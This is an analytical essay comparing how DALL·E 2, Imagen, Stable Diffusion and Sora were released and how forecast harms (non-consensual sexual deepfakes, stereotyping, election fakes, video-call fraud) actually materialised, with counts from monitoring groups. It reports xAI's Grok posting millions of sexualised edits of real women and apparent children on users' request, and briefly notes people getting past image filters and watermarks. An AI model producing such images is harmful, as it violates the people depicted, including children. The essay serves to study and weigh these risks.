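In 2022 three developers announced programs that turn a written description into a realistic picture. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April and admitted users from a waiting list. Google announced Imagen in May but released neither the code nor a demo. Stability AI, a start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August.

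Small companies were already selling voice cloning while large ones withheld it, so the effect of withholding was hard to judge. Image generators allow a better comparison because programs of roughly similar ability appeared within five months of each other under very different rules.

All three use diffusion, the method behind OpenAI's Voice Engine, to turn random noise into a picture that fits the user's description. Imagen first makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. The models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Those pictures affect what a model can draw and how it fills in details the description leaves out, such as the sex of a lawyer.

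### Three ways to release an image generator

OpenAI prepared the release of DALL·E 2 more carefully than that of GPT-3. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers in February to look for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only. About 400 people had access at first, including employees, board members, and academics and artists OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data, blocked requests that contained explicit words or famous names, checked the generated pictures, and suspended users who kept testing the limits.

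By 18 May users had made more than three million pictures, and fewer than 0.05% had been flagged as possible violations, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). If that share applied to every picture, about 1,500 at most were flagged. But OpenAI had chosen most of these users, and they knew it was watching, so the figure is weak evidence of how the public would behave. OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week, and in September it dropped the waiting list.

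Competition also influenced the timing. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's researchers were keen to release DALL·E 2 because competitors were catching up.

Google withheld Imagen, which was probably a better model than DALL·E 2. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, by Saharia, Chan and colleagues, reported that human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL·E 2's. In another test, raters saw a real photograph and an Imagen picture and chose the one that looked more real. They chose Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% when the test left out scenes with people; 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. Google gave Imagen's weakness with people as one of its reasons for not releasing the model, so not all of its reasons concerned danger.

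Stability AI also restricted access to Stable Diffusion at first. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had the model by mid-August, and that it lacked DALL·E 2's filters against pictures of public figures. Someone leaked the weights a few days before the planned release. On 22 August the company "released the whole thing", as Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), making the weights available to everyone.

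Unlike GPT-3, Stable Diffusion could run on a good gaming computer, because it needed only about seven gigabytes of graphics memory. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described two safeguards: a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a filter whose settings users could "readily" adjust. Neither could prevent abuse by someone who had downloaded the model, because the company could not enforce the licence on a private computer and users could switch the filter off.

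### What the developers expected

OpenAI published a document on DALL·E 2's risks and limitations. Its central warning, which the AI Incident Database quotes, was that without enough guardrails such models "could be used to generate a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content". OpenAI added that the models could affect how people judge whether any content is authentic.

In *DALL·E 2*, Fawzi lists the document's six main headings: explicit content, bias and representation, harassment, disinformation, economic effects, and copyright. Sexual pictures of real people had no heading of their own and fell somewhere between explicit content and harassment. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad told the radio station KQED that the company and outside researchers had also considered harmful imagery around children before the launch.

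OpenAI's technical paper on the model, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), has a much shorter passage on risk. It mostly concerns the risk of deception as the technology improves and generated pictures become easier to mistake for real ones.

Google's reasons for withholding Imagen included its weakness at depicting people, possible misuse, and the stereotypes it had learned. Google Research's *Imagen*, the web page that announced the model, mentions "potential risks of misuse" without saying what they are. Saharia and colleagues were only slightly more specific, naming harassment and misinformation in one sentence before writing four paragraphs on training data and bias.

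| Text | Deception | Bias | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 risk document | One of six headings | One of six headings | Part of two headings, explicit content and harassment |
| DALL·E 2 technical paper | Most of one paragraph | One sentence | Not in the passage on risk |
| Imagen web page | Only as unspecified misuse | Most of two paragraphs | Only as unwanted training data |
| Imagen paper | Part of one sentence | Four paragraphs, with training data | Only as unwanted training data |
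| Stable Diffusion release statement | None | None | None |

The Imagen paper cites a law article, *Sex, lies and videotape*, for its claim about harassment. The article is about deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) and free speech. Saharia and colleagues therefore seem to have known about sexual deepfakes, but a reader would have to look up the reference to learn this.

Stability AI named no harms in its release statement and referred readers to the model card, a technical description that comes with the weights. The card listed misuses, including impersonation and sexual content "without consent of the people who might see it". That wording covers only viewers' consent, not that of the person in the picture.

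OpenAI's most accurate prediction was that, even if the DALL·E 2 preview did no direct harm, demonstrating the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies", as quoted by Vox. Stability AI later confirmed that DALL·E 2 had been a main source of inspiration.

### What outsiders expected

In late 2022, three MIT researchers, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, made the clearest forecast about sexual images. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, they listed five dangers of image generators: copyright, private data, bias, disinformation and non-consensual sexual deepfakes. They thought the last was the most striking, and possibly the one regulators were least equipped to handle.

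They wrote that Stable Diffusion made it "almost-effortless" to create sexual pictures of a specific person for blackmail or harassment. Photoshop, they argued, took skill and time, and earlier AI tools needed many pictures of the victim or some technical knowledge. They expected the problem to get worse as the models improved and people built simpler interfaces for them.

They also suggested that political action and research concentrated on deception because politicians stand to lose most from fake news. Police officers, meanwhile, told victims of sexual deepfakes to "go offline". An estimated 96% of deepfake videos online were already pornographic, and almost all of those showed women. The developers could therefore have predicted the main misuse of their models from how people were using deepfakes.

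Casper and colleagues were partly describing something that had already begun, since Reddit had banned several forums for AI-made pornography by the time they wrote. So was Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress from Silicon Valley, when she wrote to the White House in September 2022, about four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. She said that people had already used it to make pornography, some of it showing real people, and urged officials to act against the release of unsafe models, if necessary through export controls. She deserves credit for noticing the problem quickly, but less for forecasting it.

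In late 2022, it was still uncertain how far the abuse would spread. Casper and colleagues predicted that anyone could become a target, which would be a much bigger problem than a few internet forums producing fake pictures of film stars.

### Counting the images

The abuse did spread to private people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how early misuse of Stable Diffusion centred on celebrities. Within months, add-on software let users target anyone who had ordinary photographs online, and most of the victims were women and girls.

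Stephen Casper and Rui-Jie Yew worked on both the 2022 forecast and this later study, so they were in effect reviewing their own prediction. However, the study's figures on how much abuse occurred come from other organisations. The table combines them with figures from other sources.

| Organisation | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence, a content-safety company | Online discussions about making sexual AI images of private people | Up 400% from 2022 to 2023 |
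| Graphika, a network-analysis company | Visitors to 34 services that make such images | More than 24 million in September 2023 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity | Illegal AI images of children on one dark-web forum in one month | 2,978 in autumn 2023 |
| IWF | AI videos of child sexual abuse that its analysts found | 13 in 2024, 3,440 in 2025 |
| National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), US | Reports of child exploitation that involve generative AI | 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024, more than a million in 2025 |
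| Thorn, a US child-safety charity | Young people who said they had been victims of a deepfake nude | About 1 in 17, in a 2024 survey |

None of these figures measures how many images exist. ActiveFence counted discussions, which can increase even if people aren't making more images. Graphika counted visitors, some of whom probably made no images, and anyone who used several of the services may have been counted more than once. It also found that spam links to such services had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of 2023. The services were evidently advertising heavily, which could have brought in many visitors who were only curious.

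The IWF's method is stricter, because trained analysts look at each image and decide whether it breaks British law. In one month of 2023, people posted about 20,000 AI images on the forum. The analysts examined the roughly 11,000 that seemed most likely to be illegal and confirmed that 2,978 were. That count is a firm minimum for one forum, but it can't be scaled up to the whole internet, because the IWF chose a forum where people were sharing such material.

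IWF analysts found 3,440 videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues cite the IWF's announcement of this as a 26,362% rise. The percentage is correct but can mislead, since it is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. The 2025 count, about nine videos a day, describes the problem better.

### Why one company can dominate the American total

NCMEC's figures are the hardest evidence of growth to interpret, even though they cover three years and rise more than two-hundredfold.

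American companies must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they find it on their services, but they don't have to search for it. The number of reports therefore depends on which companies search and how thoroughly. The vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had searched material it collected for training AI models. Such a search finds abuse images that were already on the web, most of which have no connection to image generators except that one might have been trained on them. Without Amazon's search, the total would have been far lower, even though abusers would have behaved the same.

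The earlier increase, from 4,700 to 67,000, is also hard to interpret. Kamachee and colleagues note that the category includes material such as written guides to grooming children, which someone might produce with a chatbot. NCMEC's reports are good evidence that the police and child-protection services have much more AI-related material to deal with, but they can't show how many new images abusers made.

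### What teenagers report

Surveys avoid this problem because their results do not depend on whether a company searched its servers. In late 2024, Thorn asked 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 about deepfake nudes. About one in eight said they knew someone who had been a target, and about one in 17 said they had been victims. That year, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, found that 15% of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

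The question about personal experience is more useful, because a single case at a school of a thousand can lead hundreds of students to say they have heard of one. But people can also be wrong about their own experience, and victims who never find out about a picture can't report it.

If the one-in-17 figure is roughly right, a class of 30 would typically include one or two victims. No comparable survey from before 2022 exists, so the size of the increase is unknown. Still, the automated Telegram account that had made about 100,000 such pictures by 2020 drew attention as an unusual case, and by 2024 many American schools had dealt with cases involving their own students.

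The evidence of a large increase is strong. More attention to AI could have raised the number of reports and online discussions, but is unlikely to explain both the tens of millions of visits to specialised services and the number of teenagers who say they were targeted. Police also found organised abuse. In early 2025, Europol announced dozens of arrests connected to an international group with hundreds of members that shared AI-made images of children.

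### Which tools people used

Kamachee and colleagues trace most of the abusive images to a few open-weights models, mainly altered versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a later model from another company. They know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 on any scale to make sexual images of specific people. Researchers got some sexual content past its filters, but that took effort, and OpenAI could suspend the accounts involved.

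Imagen can't be included in this comparison, because nobody outside Google could use it in 2022.

Most people who make these pictures use "nudify" services, which are websites and apps that create fake nudes for paying customers, rather than downloading a model themselves. Kamachee and colleagues describe these services, of which there are dozens, as the end of a supply chain in which a developer publishes a model, others alter it to produce sexual content, and a service puts it behind a simple website. Customers can therefore use open-weight models without any technical knowledge or even knowing what open weights are, so Stability AI's decision affected far more people than could run the model at home.

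DALL·E 2's better record may have causes other than gated access. OpenAI had also removed sexual pictures from its training data, while Stability AI had trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web pictures in which researchers later found both pornography and images of child abuse. A model trained on carefully filtered data would be harder to misuse even if its weights were published, though people might retrain it. Also, once Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022, anyone who wanted to make abusive images had little reason to try to get past DALL·E 2's filters. If Stable Diffusion had not existed, more people would have tried, and some might have succeeded.

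Even so, this is better evidence that restrictions prevented harm than anything in the GPT-2 or voice cloning cases. For at least four months, a growing number of people used DALL·E 2, and no wave of sexual images followed. Such images began to spread once a comparable model was available without enforceable restrictions.

Casper and colleagues accepted in 2022 that open models that could generate offensive images were probably inevitable, but argued that a delay would have given lawmakers and safety researchers time to prepare. They blamed OpenAI as well as Stability AI, because OpenAI had published enough about its method to help others copy it. On that view, a developer who wants to limit who has a capability has to withhold the technical details as well as the weights.

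Kamachee and colleagues found a similar concentration in video. They counted how often each of ten popular families of open-weights video models came up in searches on Reddit forums and a model-sharing site. One family accounted for about 62% of the results for models specialised in sexual content on the model-sharing site and an archive of it, compared with 41% of the results for other models. They compared only open models, so the counts can't show how much abuse came from closed ones. They also had to assume that a model popular for sexual videos in general is popular for sexual videos of real people made without their consent.

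### Grok, January 2026

For three years, the misuse generally involved open models and the services built on them, while the large companies' own products played a minor part. That changed with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

In late December 2025 X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures other people had posted. Many users asked it to undress or sexualise women, and Grok posted the results publicly in reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that in the eleven days to 8 January Grok produced about three million sexualised images, or nearly 200 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

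The group estimated these figures from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in that period. The sample is large enough to estimate the three million reliably. The estimate of 23,000 for children is less precise because it rests on only about a hundred images in the sample. Sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

The group's definition of "sexualised" matters more than its sampling. The definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and the group did not examine users' requests, so it could not determine how many of the people had consented. *The New York Times* separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two estimates cover different periods and use different definitions, but both are in the millions.

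Regulators responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. X first limited Grok's public image feature to paying subscribers and then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

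The European Union also amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps and to cover AI-made child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, too recently to have had a measurable effect. It should be easier to enforce against a company with offices and revenue in Europe than against an anonymous website or a person using a downloaded model.

X controlled the Grok service throughout, so this misuse did not depend on access to the model's weights. X could see each request and could have refused all of them, as OpenAI had done with DALL·E 2. Gated access prevents misuse only if the developer chooses to use the control it provides. Grok may have done more damage than a downloaded model could, because X supplied the photographs, the tool and the audience in one place.

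However, X was able to restrict the feature within two weeks. Stability AI could not do the same with its 2022 model, and altered copies were still circulating years later.

### Did the models stereotype?

Google withheld Imagen partly because it had learned social stereotypes from its training data. Google had already seen this in preliminary tests, so it hardly needed to forecast it. Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to depict professions according to Western gender stereotypes. It was not yet known whether models in public use would do the same, or how strongly.

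OpenAI had found the same problem in DALL·E 2 and published examples with the announcement. The model mostly drew women when asked for nurses and men when asked for chief executives. It also drew weddings and restaurants in a Western style unless the user specified another.

One cause was OpenAI's attempt to prevent sexual images. When it removed sexual pictures from the training data, the model drew fewer women in general, presumably because many of the removed pictures showed women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company then gave some of the remaining pictures more weight to correct for this. A measure against one of the two harms that Google and OpenAI worried about could therefore make the other worse.

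In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 to produce more varied people when a request did not specify race or sex. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This is hard to interpret without the starting figure, since a rise from 1% to 12% and one from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold. Researchers soon noticed that the system seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to users' requests without telling them, a method that changes the pictures but not what the model has learned.

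Independent measurements followed in 2023.

- Bloomberg journalists generated thousands of pictures with Stable Diffusion and compared them with US employment statistics. Women made up about 3% of the "judges" it drew, but 34% of actual American judges.
- Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and her colleagues found that DALL·E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for titles such as "CEO" or "director".
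- *A Friendly Face* (2023) tested three generators, including DALL·E 2, with descriptions that mentioned a character trait but no appearance, such as a threatening or a friendly person. The pictures often matched known social stereotypes, but the pattern differed from one model to another.

Bloomberg's comparison is the most informative because it shows that Stable Diffusion greatly exaggerated an existing inequality. A model that matched reality would have drawn 34% of judges as women. Luccioni's result is harder to judge without a baseline, since most chief executives of large American companies are white men, though fewer than 97%.

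The stereotyping in these pictures is well documented, but the studies did not measure its effects on people. Saharia and colleagues had warned of "significant representational harm" to people who already face discrimination. A teacher who illustrates every lesson with male scientists might discourage some girls, but nobody has shown how much harm AI-made pictures add when stereotypes are already common in advertising and stock photographs.

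Google later overcorrected for stereotypes. In February 2024 it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users got images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. Its caution in 2022 looks reasonable, since almost two years later it still had no reliable solution. But withholding Imagen did nothing to reduce stereotyped pictures, because people were making them with other models.

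### The five questions

For sexual images, the table compares Casper and colleagues with the two developers that gave warnings. It omits Stability AI, which withheld nothing for long and made no forecast in its release statement that could be scored. Casper and colleagues wrote about a model that was already public, so for them the last row shows whether the harm came from the model they named.

| Question: sexual images | OpenAI | Google | Casper and colleagues |
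|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Yes: explicit content and harassment | Yes: harassment | Yes: sexual images of specific people |
| Actor | Cannot tell: no clear culprit | Cannot tell: it named none | Cannot tell: harassers and blackmailers, with no detail |
| Timing | Yes: within five months | Yes: within four months | Yes: already under way, and widespread within a year |
| Magnitude | Cannot tell: no figure | Cannot tell: no figure | Yes: much easier to make, and aimed at private people |
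| Link | Partly: comparable models, above all Stable Diffusion | Partly: comparable models, above all Stable Diffusion | Yes: altered copies of Stable Diffusion |

Casper and colleagues had the advantage of writing months later, when they could see how people were using Stable Diffusion. But they also ranked the dangers, which the developers had not done, and their ranking was correct about sexual images. Political fakes did appear, as the case of Sora shows, but no survey suggests that they have affected one in 17 teenagers.

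| Question: bias | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Yes: stereotyped pictures | Yes: stereotyped pictures |
| Actor | Cannot tell: stereotyping needs no malicious user | Cannot tell: stereotyping needs no malicious user |
| Timing | Yes: present at the announcement | Yes: in comparable models within a year |
| Magnitude | Cannot tell: measured in pictures, not in effects on people | Cannot tell: measured in pictures, not in effects on people |
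| Link | Yes: DALL·E 2 itself | Partly: DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion |

The bias forecasts were mostly accurate, partly because they were easy to make. OpenAI and Google could test their own models for stereotypes before release, but they couldn't have used internal tests to find out how many people would want to make sexual pictures of a classmate.

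## Sora and the forecast of elections upset by fake video

While sexual deepfakes were spreading, officials and journalists worried more about elections. Their warnings peaked in 2024, when about half the world's population could vote in national elections. On 15 February that year, OpenAI showed Sora, a program that turned a written description into a realistic video of up to a minute. At first only safety testers and selected artists could use it. On 9 December, nearly five weeks after the US presidential election, OpenAI released a faster version to paying ChatGPT users (Crouse, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora*).

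### Why OpenAI waited ten months

On its announcement page, *Sora*, OpenAI wrote that experts in misinformation, hateful content and bias would test the model, and that the company was building a tool to recognise Sora's videos. It did not mention elections, but it said it could not predict all the ways people would abuse the technology.

A month later, The Wall Street Journal asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether she would be comfortable releasing Sora before November. According to *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (Hetzner, 2024), she called misinformation "a consideration" and said OpenAI would not release anything it did not feel confident about when it came to global elections. She did not promise to wait until after the vote. She also said that Sora was still "much, much more expensive" than the image generator DALL·E and that OpenAI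 was trying to lower the cost.

On 31 October 2024, Reddit users asked OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, why Sora was still not out. He replied that the company needed to improve the model, deal with impersonation and other safety problems, and find enough computing power.

Elections were therefore one of several reasons, and cost alone might have caused the delay. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety report published with the release, describes outside testers trying the product from September into December. That schedule made a launch before the election unlikely, but OpenAI may have chosen it because of the election or because the product wasn't ready earlier.

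OpenAI prepared for election misuse by building a filter for deceptive election content. In a test, the filter caught 98% of the prompts it should have caught, and about one in nine of the prompts it flagged were harmless. The test used only about 500 synthetic prompts, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop people determined to get around it. OpenAI also let only a small group of users upload pictures of real people.

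### Who else held back, and who didn't

Google had withheld a video generator before OpenAI did. When it presented Imagen Video in October 2022, it said it would not release the model or its code until it had dealt with the risk of fake, hateful or explicit content and with social stereotypes. In April 2024 Microsoft presented VASA-1, which makes a talking face from one photograph and a voice recording. Microsoft warned that people could use VASA-1 to impersonate others and said it had no plans for a demo or product until it was certain people would use the technology responsibly.

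Other companies were less cautious. The start-up Runway had introduced a text-to-video model, Gen-2, in March 2023, as TechTarget noted when OpenAI announced Sora. Gen-2's clips were short and often visibly distorted, but by the end of July 2024 the public could use three generators much closer to Sora's quality: a newer model from Runway, Luma AI's Dream Machine, and Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Anyone who wanted to make fake video for the US election had more than three months to use one of them.

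### Forecasts for the year of elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. It warned that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies", as quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In April, the Washington Post said in a headline quoted by the Atlantic Council (2024) that deepfakes threatened to upend elections around the world and that no one could stop them.

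In a poll that Elon University published in May 2024, 78% of American adults also thought it likely that people would abuse AI in ways that affected the outcome of the presidential election.

Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist, wrote in August 2024 that AI-generated misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election", though he was unsure how much (Farid and McIsaac, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, 2024). This forecast is very hard to prove wrong, because an effect on a single voter would be enough to make it true.

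CISA, the US agency that helps protect election systems, wrote before the election that generative AI would probably not create new risks but might amplify existing ones. A few academics had argued since 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown.

Unlike most release-risk forecasts, these had a deadline, because the elections were on fixed dates.

### Counting the fakes

AI fakes were a small part of the misinformation found in 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects counts from several countries.

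| Who counted | What they checked | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the 2024 elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 of its own fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Researchers in India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Researchers in Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers had examined | 1.9% |
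| News Literacy Project, US | Known misinformation about the US election | About 6% |

Meta was reporting on its own platforms and had an interest in a low figure, but the other organisations also found low shares. All the counts miss any fake that fact-checkers did not recognise as AI-made. They also don't show how many people saw each item, and a single fake video could reach more voters than a hundred misleading captions.

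In its first study of 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, examined 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024 and found examples of AI interference in 19, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. Some of the 112 had not taken place yet, so the share was bound to be too low. Later that year the institute counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. It found far more in the US campaign but called the volume "relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

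Sam Stockwell, who led this work, told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that he and his colleagues had found no conclusive evidence that AI fakes meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He explained in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that there were few such fakes compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who saw them often already agreed with them. He also reported harm from pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians, some of whom said the clips had distressed them.

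### Seventy-eight cases

Sayash Kapoor, whose test of marginal harm appears earlier, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan examined whether election fakes needed AI, a question the Turing studies did not address. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sorted all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in the 2024 elections by whether someone had meant to deceive, and estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI.

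Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases in their database. In one, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. The other 39 were deceptive, including four financial scams that used politicians' faces. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that a video editor, Photoshop expert or voice actor could have made something similar to any of the deceptive cases for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database was made with a hired actor and no AI.

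People also deceived voters with simpler tricks. Someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech in which the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said his opponent would not win.

The two researchers made these estimates themselves, and in 2023 they had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they were partly judging their own prediction. A few hundred dollars is also trivial for a party or a government but enough to stop an ordinary voter with a grudge. Stockwell found that ordinary voters made some of the fakes in 2024. AI probably did more to enable new people to fake videos than to improve what professionals could do.

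### Why so little happened

Simon and Altay say the effect was small mainly because votes are hard to change by any method. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in US general elections, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. If well-funded, honest advertising barely changes votes, an anonymous fake clip is unlikely to change many. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they also argue that people look for misinformation that fits what they already believe and could find plenty of it before AI.

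Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Generative Propaganda*, which shares its title with the DC Weekly study but comes from a different team. They found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. On this account, deceptive fakes could increase quickly if campaigns stopped fearing those consequences.

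OpenAI's delay in releasing Sora does little to explain why there was no wave of fake election video, since comparable generators were available from the summer of 2024. OpenAI had many more users than Runway or Luma AI, so an earlier release would probably have added some fakes. But most of the well-known deceptions of 2024, including the Biden robocall, used audio or still images, which other tools already produced cheaply.

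Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. They also describe an expert working group whose members all admitted at the end of 2024 that they had expected generative AI to play a bigger role that year.

### The Slovak recording

People who think a deepfake has already swung an election usually point to Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake. Slovak law bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before an election, which made the recording harder to answer. Robert Fico's Smer, which was friendlier to Russia, won with 22.9% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia got 18.0%.

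If the recording had caused the whole gap by moving people directly from one party to the other, about 74,000 voters, or 2.5% of the total, would have had to switch. That is a lot for one clip, but nobody can rule it out, because no one measured how many voters heard the recording and believed it, and there was no comparable group of Slovaks who could not have heard it. The polls were too inaccurate to settle the question. One exit poll put Šimečka's party in first place and overestimated its share by more than five points, an error that could easily hide an effect of this size.

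Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, whom Simon and Altay quote, call it "reductive" to say that a deepfake swung the election. They point to public demand for Fico's message and to the social and political conditions behind it. These could explain his victory without the recording, but they don't rule out that the recording had an effect. The case shows that someone was willing to release a fake when there was almost no time left to correct it. Because the fake was audio, the case is little evidence of what Sora's video would have added.

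### Sora 2 and the faces of real people

OpenAI took a very different approach with its next video model, Sora 2, which it launched on 30 September 2025 with an app that worked like a social network. The app was initially available by invitation in the United States and Canada, and people installed it a million times in less than five days. OpenAI had restricted videos of real people in the first Sora, but they were a main attraction of the new app, which let users record their own face and voice and allow friends to put them into videos.

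In its safety report, *Sora 2*, OpenAI prohibited using a person's likeness without permission. But it initially allowed videos of historical figures, who could not give permission, and users soon made degrading clips of Martin Luther King Jr. In mid-October, OpenAI blocked videos of King at his family's request and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same. A few days later, after the actor Bryan Cranston complained that his likeness had appeared without his consent, OpenAI promised stronger protection for living people. It also dropped its policy of allowing copyrighted characters unless their owners objected.

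The model could also produce political hoaxes. That October NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked it for videos of 20 false claims, and it produced 16, including one of a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots. The app added a moving watermark to its videos, but within days free websites offered to remove it. That autumn, fake videos of angry food aid recipients circulated during the US government shutdown, at least some apparently made with Sora. Fox News reported on several as if they were real and then rewrote its article.

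These hoaxes are the clearest evidence that OpenAI was right to worry about what Sora could do. They came a year after the election Murati had been asked about. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close the Sora app, less than six months after launching it.

### A video call that cost $25 million

The best-documented crime using fake video was a corporate fraud unrelated to elections. It took place in January 2024, a month before OpenAI announced Sora. An employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup got a message, supposedly from the company's finance chief in Britain, about a secret transaction. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. He then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million, to five bank accounts.

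The fraudsters may not have needed very advanced software. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the fakes in advance from existing videos of Arup's staff. The figures on the screen gave orders but did not really talk with the employee, and the call ended abruptly.

Frauds like this appear to be rare but can be very expensive. This one call cost almost as much as all the AI-related business email compromise that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. A company can defend itself cheaply by having staff call back on a known number before they pay.

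### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Fakes became more sophisticated after 2024. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) found that people had used AI in 2025 elections to run financial scams, discourage voting and spread disinformation that was harder to debunk. Days before Ireland's October presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win with 63% of the vote.

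The US midterms of November 2026 were the country's first national elections after Sora's release, and campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted at least 164 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads by early September. By mid-October, the count was 220 and spending had reached $137 million, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported total spending more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

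The factor of 3,000 is so large partly because campaigns spent so little on such advertisements in 2024, an implied total of about $60,000. The 2026 total was still under 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for all midterm advertising. The Wesleyan count also includes advertisements that AI only enhanced, which may not have deceived anyone.

Some AI campaign videos clearly showed things that never happened. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) described scenes with defaced Bibles and a board game that included a "Death to America" card. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI material, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

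James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. His win doesn't show that the fakes had no effect, because Republicans did badly in many races and he might have won by more without the fakes. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar groups of voters who did and did not see the advertisements. The results therefore don't establish the first half of the title of Javaid's article about them (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Bode and Groome (2026) were more cautious in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, writing after the midterms that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness in elections remained open.

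AI-made political video became much more common once good generators were widely available, as the forecasts implied. The predicted effect on election results has not appeared, though nobody has yet had time to study the 2026 elections properly.

### Doubting what is real

Counting fakes can miss less direct harms. If voters know that any video could be fake, they may stop believing genuine ones, a concern experts raised before the midterms in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026). A politician caught on camera can also say the recording is AI, a problem researchers call the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly left the liar's dividend out of their reassuring conclusion.

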